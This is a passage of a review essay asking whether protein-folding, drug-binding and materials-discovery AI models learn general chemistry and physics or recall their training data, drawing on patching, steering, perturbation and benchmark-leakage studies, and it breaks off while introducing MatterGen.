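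## What happens inside a protein-folding model?

A protein usually settles into a shape with low free energy, which depends on the protein's sequence and the arrangement of its atoms. In principle, a program could predict the structure by calculating the energy of every possible shape and choosing the one with the lowest. Older programs such as Rosetta work roughly like this, using an energy formula that researchers designed by hand. But an accurate formula is hard to write, and there are far too many shapes to check them all.

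Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, proposed that AlphaFold2 had learned an approximate energy function, meaning a score that is best near the real structure, not a physical energy. They thought the model still needed help searching for that structure. Coevolution in the alignment would bring it close, and its later layers would then improve the structure step by step. If they are right, AlphaFold2 has a general mechanism that could work on a new fold, given a good starting point.

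### Ranking right and wrong structures

To test this, Roney and Ovchinnikov took 133 proteins with known structures and thousands of decoys for each. Decoys are computer-generated structures, some nearly right and others badly wrong. AlphaFold2 can accept the structure of a related protein as an extra input, called a template. The researchers gave it each decoy as a template, together with the protein's real sequence but no alignment. They hid the decoy's own sequence, because AlphaFold2 was overconfident when that closely matched the real one. They then scored each decoy as

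$$\text{score} = \text{pLDDT} \times \text{pTM} \times \text{TM}(\text{decoy}, \text{output}),$$

where pTM is the network's own estimate of its TM-score. The last factor lowers the score if AlphaFold2 changed the decoy a lot.

These scores had an average rank correlation of 0.925 with the decoys' true quality, compared with 0.760 for Rosetta's energy formula and 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network designed to judge structures. Yet when AlphaFold2 had neither a template nor an alignment, its predictions for these proteins had an average TM-score of only 0.408. As the hypothesis predicts, it could identify good structures that it could not generate without that input.

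AlphaFold2 could have produced the same result by recall if it had stored the real structures and scored each decoy by its resemblance to them. Roney and Ovchinnikov therefore repeated the test on proteins from CASP14, the 2020 round of the prediction competition, and AlphaFold2 beat every method entered in the competition's category for judging structures. That makes recall of the exact proteins less likely, though many of them may have had folds it had seen in training.

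Chakravarty and colleagues later used the same ranking method on fold-switching proteins, which have two real structures, one usually more stable than the other. The method picked the more stable fold 50% of the time, no better than chance. This is strong evidence that the model hasn't learned an accurate energy function. It could still have learned a rough one, because telling a real structure from a distorted one is much easier than comparing two real folds, whose energies may be close. The more stable fold can also depend on binding partners that the ranking method leaves out.

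### Turning a helix into a hairpin

The ranking test uses only the network's outputs. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, instead changed the internal states of three models: ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1, an open model similar in design to AlphaFold 3. The central part of each model is called the trunk (the Evoformer in OpenFold). It stores a list of numbers for each residue and another for each pair of residues, and updates both over 48 blocks of layers.

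The researchers studied whether a stretch of protein forms a helix or a hairpin, in which the chain turns and runs back alongside itself. They chose 200 target proteins and paired each helix or hairpin in those proteins with ten regions of the opposite kind from other proteins. This gave about 10,000 patching experiments, each on a region of 15 to 20 residues. In each, they copied the model's internal state for the donor region into its run on the target and checked whether the target's predicted structure now contained the donor's motif.

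Copying both kinds of state in all 48 blocks worked about 40% of the time. The researchers then took the roughly 4,000 successful cases and patched only one kind of state in one block. In ESMFold and OpenFold, patching the residue states worked mainly in the early blocks, and patching the pair states worked in later ones. The pattern held when they included the cases that had failed, though success rates were lower.

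Cutting the route from residue states to pair states in ESMFold's first blocks stopped the early patches from working. So the early blocks seem to write information about individual residues into the pair states, and the later blocks seem to use the pair states to determine the shape. Boltz-1 fits this pattern less closely. Its early stage is mostly in the module that processes the alignment, and patching its pair states worked across nearly all the remaining blocks.

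### Changing the charge without changing the sequence

To find out what the early blocks pass on, Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that represents electric charge. They averaged the states of positively charged residues in 200 helical proteins and subtracted the average for negatively charged ones. They then took pairs of helices joined by a turn and steered one helix towards positive charge and the other towards negative, without changing the amino acid sequence. In real hairpins, opposite charges on facing strands can help hold them together.

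Steering in the early blocks produced hairpins in all three models. In ESMFold, giving both strands of existing hairpins the same charge also pushed the strands about 10 Å further apart. In all three models, stronger steering changed the distance more, and random directions of matched size had weaker effects. Steering along a direction for how strongly residues avoid water instead turned the oily side of a helix outwards. These controls make it unlikely that the hairpins resulted from general disruption.

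In the later blocks, a linear probe predicted the distance between two residues from their pair state, accounting for about 90% of the variation. Moving the pair states along the probe's direction brought strands together and again produced hairpins. But this took a shift of 20 standard deviations, which may have pushed the models well outside their normal range.

Lu and colleagues also found that pair states from one model could partly replace those of another after a linear conversion. When they patched states into a single block of ESMFold, the best success rate was about 22% with ESMFold's own states, 15% with OpenFold's and 10% with Boltz-1's. The three models may have learned the same method. But they were trained on the same public collection of protein structures, so their internal states could also be alike because they memorized similar structures.

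The charge experiments are good evidence that these models use chemical properties to predict structure, but they don't show that the models have learned physics. A network could learn from examples that opposite charges on either side of a turn often occur with a hairpin. The experiments also don't show that the rule extends to new folds, because hairpins and helices appear throughout the training data, whichever folds they belong to. The researchers also transferred larger pieces, including four-stranded sheets and contacts between residues more than 100 positions apart, but they did not test whether the models had trained on similar arrangements. They note that some patched structures had clashing atoms or broken chains, and that the real proteins might not take the new shapes.

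### How much does the alignment contribute?

*AlphaInterp*, by two of the researchers who ran the mutation tests on AlphaFold 3, gives a less favorable account of what that model has learned. They ran AlphaFold 3 on 400 single-chain proteins, and its average TM-score was 0.94 with alignments and 0.54 without.

They conclude that AlphaFold 3 fails without an alignment whether or not a protein was in its training data. The 400 proteins alone can't show this, because all of them were published after the training cutoff. Half had relatives in the older data, but none was itself a training example. Better evidence comes from 100 older proteins in five groups. The proteins in each group share a fold but have little similarity in sequence. With alignments, matching parts of the predicted structures within a group differed by about 3.1 Å on average. Without alignments they differed by 12.8 Å, although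 AlphaFold 3 had probably trained on many of these proteins.

A familiar sequence does not seem to be enough for AlphaFold 3 to retrieve a stored structure. It may sometimes be enough for AlphaFold2, which predicted the paired form of XCL1 from the sequence alone.

However, the alignment can be very small. For 61 of the new proteins, the researchers replaced it with 1, 5 or 10 sequences. Ten close relatives, each more than 80% identical to the protein, helped very little. Ten relatives picked at random, which were about 42% identical on average, gave predictions nearly as accurate as those from the full alignment. Sequences taken from other proteins' alignments did not help. In a larger group of 183 proteins, structures predicted from ten moderately distant relatives had an average TM-score of 0.92 against the full-alignment predictions.

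With the sequence of one distant relative, AlphaFold 3 recovered 67.5% of the long-range contacts between residues that had stayed the same, against 31.5% with one close relative. This is a problem for the idea that it predicts structure mainly from coevolution, because detecting that two positions change together requires many sequences. A single relative shows only which residues are the same and which are different. A residue that is unchanged in a distant relative is more likely to be important to the structure than one that is unchanged in a close relative, which has had little time to change.

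The researchers also shuffled columns of the alignments to remove the coevolutionary signal. Accuracy held up until they had shuffled more than 40% of the columns. Even with 99% shuffled, the average TM-score stayed above 0.5, so the predictions usually had roughly the right fold. Most of the missing information must have come from the network's weights.

A second version of the *AlphaInterp* abstract calls AlphaFold 3 "a very sensitive fold recognition algorithm". Fold recognition is an older approach that matches a new sequence to a library of known folds. On this account, AlphaFold 3 uses a few diverse related sequences to tell which positions matter, then uses that pattern to select a fold stored in its weights.

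The results fit that description well, but they also fit Roney and Ovchinnikov's hypothesis. A few relatives might be enough to start the search near the right shape, and a learned energy function could then guide it to the final structure. To choose between these explanations, we would need to test proteins with folds absent from training. The proteins that *AlphaInterp* calls novel are new only in sequence, and many probably have familiar folds.

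*Dissecting the Black Box of AlphaFold in Protein–Protein Complex Assembly* reports that coevolution between proteins is not a major influence on how AlphaFold puts them together, and that the shapes of the individual proteins and patterns at the surfaces where they meet matter more. Those surface patterns could likewise be general rules or remembered examples.

AlphaFold 3's internal states sometimes show uncertainty that is not visible in its final structure. In a test on 46 pairs of fold-switching structures, it usually predicted nearly the same shape for both members of a pair. But its internal distance estimates were more uncertain in the switching regions than elsewhere in the same proteins. The average confidence score (pLDDT) was also lower in those regions, 77 compared with 82, though 77 still counts as reasonably confident.

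### Weakening AlphaFold2's weights

Mehta (2026), in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, altered the weights themselves and watched how the predicted structure fell apart. For a growing number of Evoformer blocks, starting with the first, Mehta replaced each array of weights W with

$$W' = \lambda\, G_\sigma(W),$$

where $G_\sigma$ blurs neighbouring weights together slightly and λ shrinks them all. In the main experiments λ was 0.75. Shrinking made up more than 99% of the total change by the study's measure, so this was mostly a test of weakening the network.

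The main test protein was ubiquitin, whose stability researchers have studied for decades. At 84 of the 192 settings, the damage broke three groups of contacts, but not all at once. The group that experiments had found least stable broke first every time. The contacts of the folding nucleus, the most stable part, lasted longest at 67 of these settings and tied for longest at the other 17. Random noise of the same size produced broken chains instead of this orderly unfolding.

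Mehta argues that the weights contain more about a protein than its final structure. That seems likely for ubiquitin, but it doesn't rule out recall. AlphaFold2 almost certainly trained on ubiquitin, and a stored structure could fall apart in this order if the network had stored the protein's stable core more robustly than its flexible ends. The 84 settings are variations on one experiment with one protein, so they aren't independent tests. Mehta used small alignments of 64 sequences to make the effects of the weights easier to detect, so a standard run may behave differently.

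Weakening AlphaFold2's weights can fail to reveal a fold that the network is able to produce. KaiB, a protein that switches between two folds, is an example. AlphaFold2 normally predicts only one of them, and none of the five versions that Mehta weakened produced the other. Mehta takes this as a sign that what the network learned about KaiB is incomplete, but Chakravarty and colleagues point out that AlphaFold2 can predict the missing fold when it gets a different input.

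### Features in ESMFold

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, trained sparse autoencoders on five blocks of ESMFold's trunk and used a language model to name the features. To find out what the trunk adds to the protein language model that supplies its input, they compared probes that used only the protein language model's states with probes that also used the trunk's features.

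They scored the probes from 0.5, which is chance level, to 1, which is perfect:

| Property | Language model only | With the trunk's features |
|---|---|---|
| Whether two residues touch | 0.636 | 0.954 |
| Whether paired strands run the same way | 0.873 | 0.959 |
| Whether a residue is in an active site | 0.978 | 0.984 |
| Whether a residue is buried | 0.827 | 0.827 |

The trunk adds a lot of information about how residues relate to one another and almost none about individual residues. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that later blocks build up information about distances in the pair states. *How Do Co-folding Models Organize Structural Information?* likewise found that the pair states of Boltz-1 encode the geometry of each chain and how molecules are arranged relative to one another.

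Liu and colleagues then traced which earlier features influenced which later ones. About 73% of these links agreed with known biochemistry. For example, a feature for leucine influenced a feature for long-range contacts. Leucine is an oily amino acid that tends to be buried inside the protein, where residues are often packed against distant parts of the chain. Among the links that didn't fit was one from glycine and histidine to disulfide bonds, which only cysteine forms. The 73% is not as impressive as it sounds, because it is easy to find a plausible reason why two features of a protein should be related. It would be useful to check how often randomly paired features also seem to agree with known biochemistry.

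Like other features, these alone can't show whether ESMFold computes each contact or retrieves it from memory. The trunk's input may already depend heavily on recall. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes earlier work that found protein language models predict structure mainly by memorizing and retrieving patterns of coevolving residues. ESMFold needs no alignment, but it may use information about protein families that its language model stored during training.

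A more direct approach is to degrade the input and see which features remain active. *bish-bash-fold* did this with AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, by reducing the alignment and sequence information. It sorted features into those the alignment switches on, those the alignment switches off, those driven by the sequence, and those that reflect the model's prior expectations. The last group is a natural place to look for stored folds, but it could also contain general expectations about protein shapes. AlphaFold 3's features were less sensitive to the loss of input than Boltz-2's.

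### A simple rule for choosing between folds

Lauren Porter's group, which produced much of the evidence for recall in fold switchers, has also begun to look inside AlphaFold. In *Looking inside AlphaFold's black box*, Clore, Thole and colleagues (2026) report that a linear classifier can sometimes reproduce AlphaFold's choice between two folds. Like a linear probe, the classifier adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Using the classifier, the researchers identified some mutations that can be enough to switch a protein's fold and others that make AlphaFold predict the wrong structure.

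This looks like selection from a short list. A weighted sum can determine which of two folds the model predicts, but it can't produce the coordinates of either, so the rest of the network has to supply them. The rule may still reflect real chemistry. If each mutation makes one fold more or less stable by a roughly fixed amount, a weighted sum would also determine which fold the real protein adopts.

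A related paper from the group, *AlphaFold reveals but sometimes distorts an organizational principle of protein folding* (2026), suggests that AlphaFold has learned a real principle of folding without being taught it, but often misapplies it. In the proteins studied, a surprisingly small number of "gating" residues controlled which structures were possible. AlphaFold often gave too much influence to too few residues, or to the wrong ones. By editing an alignment using the principle, the researchers recovered a structure that AlphaFold had predicted incorrectly with high confidence.

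### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Most of this evidence is compatible with two different accounts. In one, the models have learned chemical and geometric rules that they can use to build a fold absent from their training data. In the other, they use chemical features mainly to select a fold from that data, then adjust it to fit the new sequence. Steering charge should change the prediction in both cases, because the models could use charge either to build a structure or to select one.

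The OpenFold retraining results support the first account for ordinary proteins, since the network could assemble familiar pieces into folds that were missing from its training data. CFold's failures on fold switchers support the second account for unusual folds. But the OpenFold researchers tested accuracy without examining the internal mechanism. Lu and colleagues and *AlphaInterp* did examine the mechanism, but in models trained on the usual data.

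A better experiment would combine these methods. Researchers could train two copies of OpenFold, one on all the usual data and one without any protein that has certain folds. They would have to search for those folds by shape as well as sequence, and remove them from any predicted structures used in training. To allow for the smaller amount of data, the first copy should lose the same number of proteins at random. The researchers could then give both copies the same tests on proteins with the withheld folds:

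| Test | If the rules generalize | If the model selects a stored fold |
|---|---|---|
| Five to ten diverse relatives as the alignment | Both copies do about equally well | The copy without the folds does much worse |
| Ranking decoys without an alignment | Both copies rank them about equally well | The copy without the folds prefers decoys that resemble its training data |
| Steering charge on distant parts of the chain | Both copies change the structure in similar ways | The copy without the folds changes little, or jumps to a fold it trained on |

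The test with few relatives would probably be the most informative. A full alignment may contain enough coevolution for a model to infer contacts and build the fold from them, even if it had not stored the fold. Five relatives provide far too little coevolution for that, so the weights would have to supply the rest. If the copy that never trained on the fold still got it right, stored folds could not explain its success. If it failed, the researchers could add relatives until it succeeded, which would measure how much evidence the stored fold had been replacing.

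The tests should score the arrangement of distant parts of the chain, because both copies would have trained on plenty of helices and hairpins. The withheld folds should include some rare ones, because a model might have general rules for common arrangements and rely on stored examples for the rest. An average over all folds would hide this difference.

This experiment is feasible, since researchers have already retrained OpenFold many times, but it would not show whether the rules hold for real proteins. To test that, laboratories would have to make proteins with altered charges and compare their structures with the steered predictions. Lu and colleagues suggest starting with proteins that change shape in response to acidity, such as the influenza protein hemagglutinin, in which researchers have found a histidine that affects the change.

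## Do drug-binding models know chemistry or remember complexes?

Most drugs are small molecules that work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. To improve a drug, chemists need to know its pose, meaning the position, orientation and shape it takes in the pocket. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix predict the protein's structure and the pose together. Their inputs are the protein's sequence and a description of the molecule's atoms and bonds.

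When AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's structure, related sequences provide evidence about which residues touch. A drug molecule has no such sequences, so a co-folding model has to learn about binding from known complexes. Jacobs (2025), in *AI models for drug design fail in physics*, says only about 100,000 of these are available for training.

The usual measure of success is the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) between the predicted pose and the one found by experiment:

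$$\text{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i^2}$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance between atom i's predicted and true positions after the two binding sites are aligned. By convention, a pose counts as correct if its RMSD is below 2 Å, which is slightly longer than a bond between two carbon atoms. Because the distances are squared, large local errors count heavily. If 16 atoms of a 20-atom molecule are placed exactly right and the other four are each 5 Å off, the RMSD is 2.24 Å and the pose counts as incorrect.

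AlphaFold 3 got 80.5% of poses right on PoseBusters, a standard benchmark, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*. Its accuracy rose to 93.2% when it was given the location of the binding pocket. Given the same information, AutoDock Vina, an older docking program that searches for a good fit using a physics-based score, gets only about 60% right, as Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) note in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*.

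### Runs N' Poses

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, asked how much of this success depends on similar complexes in the training data. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 complexes released after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff for the four models named above. Since a date cutoff lets near copies through, they also scored each complex against its closest match in the older data:

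$$\text{similarity} = 100 \times (\text{share of the pocket that matches}) \times (\text{overlap of the two molecules}).$$

The overlap runs from 0 to 1 and covers both shape and chemical features. If 90% of the pocket matches, an overlap of 0.7 gives a similarity of 63, while an overlap of 0.3 gives only 27. Besides the usual RMSD below 2 Å, a prediction also needed a score above 0.8 on a version of lDDT that checks distances between the molecule and the protein.

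All four models did worse as similarity fell. Walters's *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go* describes the decline as almost linear, and results were clearly below the usual 80–90% once similarity dropped under 80. IPT Online's *Co-Folding Models* reports a success rate of about 20% for the most novel poses. The least similar group is small. The version of the benchmark on Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* (2025), which leaves out molecules with many relatives in the training data, has 477 complexes with a similarity above 80 and only 76 below 20. A success rate of 20% on 76 complexes has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, much too small to explain the drop.

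By the same measure, 87% of the PoseBusters complexes have a similarity above 50, so AlphaFold 3's result there says little about unfamiliar complexes.

The decline remained when Škrinjar and colleagues kept only one complex from each cluster of similar ones, and when they counted the best of a model's 25 predictions instead of its top-ranked one. More data didn't remove it either. Boltz-2 trained on over 25,000 more database entries than Boltz-1. These entries gave more of the test complexes a close match in the training data, but Boltz-2 was not discernibly more accurate than Boltz-1 on complexes that still lacked one. We would expect this if the new entries mainly gave the model more cases to recall.

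A chemist can't calculate the similarity score for a new molecule until a laboratory has solved the structure, because the score uses the molecule's true shape in the pocket, which is part of what the model has to predict.

### Are the unfamiliar complexes harder?

To check whether the far complexes were harder in general, Škrinjar and colleagues ran Glide, a physics-based docking program, on both near and far complexes. They gave it each protein in the exact shape it takes in the complex, and it did about equally well on both groups. Using that shape makes the task easier, because the protein already has a space that fits the molecule, but the result does suggest that the far complexes involve no unusual physics.

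When Glide instead used the protein structures predicted by AlphaFold 3, its success again fell as similarity decreased. The co-folding models usually found the right pocket and placed its residues roughly correctly, but small errors in a pocket can make docking fail.

The researchers also built a copying baseline. It took the closest training complex, laid the new molecule over the one in that complex where their structures matched, and adjusted the result to remove clashes. For complexes with high similarity, this did nearly as well as AlphaFold 3, especially when RMSD was the only criterion. The researchers used the true structure to choose which training complex to copy, which gave the baseline an advantage. Even so, a correct pose for a familiar complex is weak evidence that a model has learned any chemistry.

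The models did better on unfamiliar complexes when the molecule was common, as with relatives of amino acids, nucleotides and the helper molecules that many enzymes use. Such molecules account for most of the successes at low similarity to the training data. They appear there in many different pockets, whereas most drug-like molecules appear in only a few, so the models may have learned something more general about how the common ones bind.

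### Destroying the binding site

Masters and colleagues used a perturbation test, starting with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They changed the 11 residues whose side chains touch ATP. In one version, they replaced all 11 with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed the side chains that hold ATP in place. In another, they filled the pocket with phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily. In a third, they replaced each residue with one of very different size and polarity.

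AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom all kept ATP in much the same pose after the glycine change. In the other two versions, some of the models shifted ATP, but they still tended to place it in the original pocket, sometimes with overlapping atoms.

The glycine result is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because ATP can still bind to the protein's backbone. The researchers ran physics simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound, and got 61% for the normal protein and 42% for the glycine version. The figure was zero for the other two versions, so the models' predictions for those were probably wrong.

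The team then made the same three kinds of change to 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Whichever change they made, more than half of the poses the model had originally got right stayed within 2 Å of the original pose. The model's confidence scores were little help in spotting these cases. Among predictions with a confidence above 80, 78% had the original pose when the site was intact, and between 42% and 52% still had it when the site was disrupted.

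Changing the molecule gave more mixed results. Glucose binds to one enzyme mainly through hydrogen bonds, which Masters and colleagues removed by adding methyl groups one at a time. In their simulations, glucose stayed bound 81% of the time with one methyl group, 6% with two and never with three or more. AlphaFold 3 moved it out of the pocket gradually, while Boltz-1 left it close to its original place even with every group added. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group, which they count as the right response, although glucose usually stayed bound at that point in their simulations.

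They also replaced ATP's negatively charged phosphates with positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel. One such group made little difference to any model's prediction, but with three, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the molecule partly out of the pocket, so these two models seem to have learned something about charge.

In the paper's published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that these models were designed for pairs known to bind, so their failure to recognize pairs that don't was unsurprising. Another wanted to exclude predictions with a confidence below 90, since confidence had fallen below that level in the altered examples. Masters and colleagues replied that AlphaFold 3 got about 80% of the 285 intact complexes right, yet fewer than 5% of the 285 scored above 90.

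The same reviewer argued that a few mutations hardly change the alignment, so the models receive almost the same evidence. This is also a likely reason AlphaFold 3 is so insensitive to mutations when it predicts proteins alone. The researchers answered that an alignment contains no coevolution between a protein and a drug, and that Chai-1 made similar mistakes without relying on an alignment. But an alignment can still lead a model to predict the unmutated pocket, and the model may then place the drug in it.

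Nobody has made the altered proteins, so the case against the models depends on the simulations. Simpler physics methods did badly too. A quick energy calculation on the predicted structures scored ATP as binding more tightly to the pocket full of phenylalanine than to the normal one.

Jacobs quotes Lill as saying the models "only recognize patterns that they have seen before". The experiments don't show that these patterns are whole stored complexes. In a further test on the protein MEK1, three of the four models also kept the inhibitor in place after every change, even though the training data did not include MEK1's complex with that inhibitor. They could have been recalling a related complex or using a heuristic, such as putting a small molecule in the pocket where similar proteins usually hold one.

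### The usual pocket

Molecules that bind outside a protein's main pocket offer a way to test that heuristic. Many proteins have a main, or orthosteric, pocket, where their natural partner binds, and a second, allosteric one elsewhere. Walters describes a study in which Eva Nittinger and colleagues at AstraZeneca tested co-folding models on 16 proteins with known structures for both kinds of binding. The models often put the allosteric molecules in the main pocket. When Walters repeated the test with Boltz-1, most of the allosteric poses were more than 10 Å off.

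All these structures dated from before 2021, so the models had probably trained on them, and a model that recalled individual complexes should have got them right. Walters suggests that the many training examples of molecules in the main pocket outweighed the few in the other one. The errors look more like the result of using a heuristic, or of blending training examples dominated by the most common case, than of copying individual complexes.

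### New molecules for a familiar protein

The best evidence in the models' favour comes from Mac1, part of a SARS-CoV-2 protein that researchers hope to block with drugs. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) used unpublished structures of 551 molecules bound to Mac1, 489 of them clear enough to serve as a test. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% of the 489 within 2 Å of their experimental positions, and Boltz-2 placed 53%. DOCK3.7, a conventional docking program working from one fixed structure of the protein, placed 40%.

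Many of the molecules had little in common with those in Mac1 structures published before AlphaFold 3's training cutoff. Yet the model's error was not meaningfully related to a molecule's chemical similarity to those earlier ones. It placed some of the least similar molecules within 1 Å, including two without the double ring that many Mac1 molecules share with ATP. Boltz-2 had a later cutoff, so its training data could have included more Mac1 structures, but it did worse, which also counts against a simple recall explanation.

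However, the protein itself was already well covered in public data. Up to 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 molecules were in public databases before the cutoffs. All 551 new ones bind in the same site, and most belong to four chemical families. Kim and colleagues also compared molecules by chemical structure, whereas Runs N' Poses compares them by the shape they take when bound. Škrinjar and colleagues found that chemical comparisons can miss molecules that bind in almost the same way. Many of the Mac1 complexes might therefore count as similar to the training data by the Runs N' Poses measure, so the two studies need not conflict. It would help to know how well a copying baseline does on Mac1.

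AlphaFold 3 was much worse at predicting how Mac1 changes shape. In 19 complexes the protein's backbone was twisted near the molecule, and the model predicted this in four. In another 20 a loop had swung open, and the model missed it every time. It often placed the molecule correctly anyway. Kim and colleagues take this as further evidence that co-folding models learn particular patterns of interaction instead of the underlying physics. Such patterns could still help a chemist modify a known series of molecules, even if they fail on a new protein.

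### Pearl, IsoDDE and other newer systems

Several developers have since reported better results on complexes unlike those in the training data. Genesis Molecular AI trained its Pearl model partly on artificial data from physics-based methods. In the company's own tests on Runs N' Poses, Pearl did better than earlier models. But its success rate still fell considerably for unfamiliar pockets and molecules, as Walters points out in *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*. The tests also counted the best of five predictions, which a user can't identify without the true structure. OpenFold3-preview, an open model, showed a similar decline in its developers' tests.

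Genesis Molecular AI's *Zero-shot Pearl System Surpasses All Cofolding Models on OpenBind* (2026) reports that Pearl also beat the other co-folding models on a new public dataset from the OpenBind consortium. The consortium's analysis covers 802 sets of complexes, all involving one viral protein, so this too is mainly a test of new molecules on a single target.

Isomorphic Labs reports that its IsoDDE system does better than AlphaFold 3 on the difficult Runs N' Poses cases. This is again the developer's own measurement, and BioAtlas' *induced fit out of distribution cofolding* lists as an open question how new kinds of molecules and proteins are kept separate from the training data.

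Better accuracy at the same distance from the training data would be an advance, since Boltz-2's additional data did not produce it. But the distance has to be measured from everything the new model trained on, including, for Pearl, the artificial structures that a search of the public database would miss.

### Does it bind, and how strongly?

A correct pose doesn't show whether a molecule binds well enough to be a drug. Kim and colleagues measured how often a score ranked a true binder above a non-binder, using molecules that docking programs had selected for three other proteins and laboratories had then tested. Guessing would give 50%. AlphaFold 3's confidence scored 46–61%, depending on the protein, compared with 71–79% for docking, which had an advantage because it had chosen the molecules. Boltz-2, which has a separate part for predicting binding strength, scored 68–84%.

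Near copies have also been a problem for models that predict binding strength. Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) noted in *Leak Proof PDBBind* that overlap within the PDBbind collection had made it controversial whether newer methods were improving at all. When Graber and colleagues retrained two published networks without the near copies, one lost much more accuracy than the other, so the leakage had inflated its scores more.

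On the 202 Mac1 molecules with fully measured potencies, Boltz-2's predictions were off by an average of 1.19 logarithmic units, or about fifteenfold, mostly because it overestimated potency. Giving every molecule the average potency would have given an error of only 0.68. But Boltz-2 ranked the molecules fairly well, with a correlation of 0.6, and a linear correction fitted to the measured values cut its error to 0.54. A chemist who has already measured some molecules in a series could make a similar correction before using the model to choose the next ones.

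## Have materials models found new compounds or rediscovered known ones?

Researchers test folding and drug-binding models by comparing each prediction with a structure determined in a laboratory. A model that proposes new crystals needs a different test, because a new crystal has no published structure to compare with. Researchers have to show that the crystal can exist and that nobody has reported it before. Most disputes about materials models are about whether the crystals were already known.

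### How programs describe and compare crystals

A crystal is an arrangement of atoms that repeats in every direction. Its composition gives the proportions of its elements, so TaCr2O6 has two chromium atoms and six oxygen atoms for every tantalum atom. Composition alone doesn't identify a crystal, since pencil lead and diamond are both pure carbon with the atoms laid out differently (Helix, 2026). Programs therefore describe a crystal by its unit cell, a small box of atoms whose copies fill space side by side.

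Every crystal has many correct unit cells. A unit cell twice as long with twice as many atoms describes the same crystal, and so does a rotated one. To check whether two crystals are the same, a matching program searches for a rotation, shift or change of unit cell that aligns their atoms within a set tolerance.

To estimate whether a crystal could exist, researchers calculate its energy with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics. The energy has to be low compared with the alternatives, because the same atoms might be more stable as a mixture of other crystals. The usual measure is the energy above the hull:

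$$E_{\text{hull}} = E - \min \sum_i x_i E_i$$

Here E is the crystal's energy per atom. The minimum is over all mixtures of known crystals with the same overall composition, and $x_i$ is the share of atoms in crystal i. Suppose the pure elements A and B have an energy of 0 and the known compound AB has −1.0 electronvolts (eV) per atom. For a new compound A3B, the lowest-energy mixture has half its atoms in AB and half in pure A, which gives −0.5 eV per atom. If A3B has an energy of −0.45 eV per atom, it is 0.05 eV per atom above the hull. Crystals slightly above the hull can still exist, as diamond does.

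A crystal can have a good calculated energy even if no one knows how to make it. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tested seven language models on finding new heat-conducting insulators for computer chips. The models found between 1.3 and 4.0 candidates per run that passed the calculations, but the company lists only one candidate with a plausible route for making it.

Disorder makes crystals harder to compare. In many real crystals, several elements share one kind of site in a random pattern, so a site might hold chromium in two thirds of the boxes and tantalum in the rest. Standard DFT calculations need a definite atom at every site, so researchers approximate the random pattern with a larger box in which every atom has a fixed place. One disordered crystal has many such ordered versions. If a model proposes one of them, a simple matching program will classify it as new,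 although a chemist who tried to make it would probably get the known disordered crystal.

### GNoME and the A-Lab

In 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of which it classed as stable. The 2.2 million included 52,000 layered compounds similar to graphene and 528 possible lithium-ion conductors for batteries, according to Briefly's *AI is dreaming up millions of new materials. Are they any good?* *Google DeepMind's AI Dreamed Up 380,000 New Materials* reports that the team started with 69,000 materials from a public database. The team produced many of the candidates by substituting elements in known crystals, and used a neural network to predict which would be stable. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of the researchers, said that in physics "you almost always want to generalize out of domain".

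The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of GNoME's results. According to The Stack, they concluded that a large fraction of the 384,870 stable compositions had structures already listed in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the largest database of its kind. They also objected to calling the compounds "materials", a word they reserve for compounds with some evidence of usefulness. By that standard, they wrote, the GNoME paper reported no new materials.

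A compound with a known structure can still be new, since hundreds of compounds share the atomic arrangement of table salt. Similarity to known crystals is also weak evidence of recall, because substituting elements in those crystals naturally produces similar structures. GNoME's network predicts energies, so the test for recall is whether its predictions hold for crystals unlike those it trained on.

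According to Winsome Marketing, DeepMind responded by pointing to more than 700 GNoME compounds that other researchers had made independently. It also cited several previously unknown caesium compounds that chemists had found with the help of GNoME's structures. This is good evidence that many of the stability predictions were right. But 700 is about 0.2% of the stable candidates, and chemists may have been more likely to make the ones that resembled compounds they already knew. Robert Palgrave, a chemist who has criticized several of these projects, told 404 Media that a few ideas for exceptionally useful compounds would be better than a million unsorted ones.

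The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley whose results were published alongside GNoME's, went further by trying to make its compounds. According to Nature, the system devised recipes for compounds that DFT had predicted but nobody had made. Robots carried out the recipes, and the system analysed the products to check whether they matched the targets.

Leeman, Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's results and found that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds, whereas the A-Lab had been aiming for ordered versions of them. The robots had made real crystals, so the errors lay in the list of targets and in the automatic reading of the X-ray measurements. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues corrected their A-Lab paper in an *Author Correction* (2026) but did not withdraw it.

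### MatterGen's stricter check

Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystals directly. It starts with random atoms in a random box and adjusts the elements, positions and box shape step by step until they form a plausible crystal. Users can request a property, such as stiffness. Microsoft presented it as a way to explore beyond known materials.

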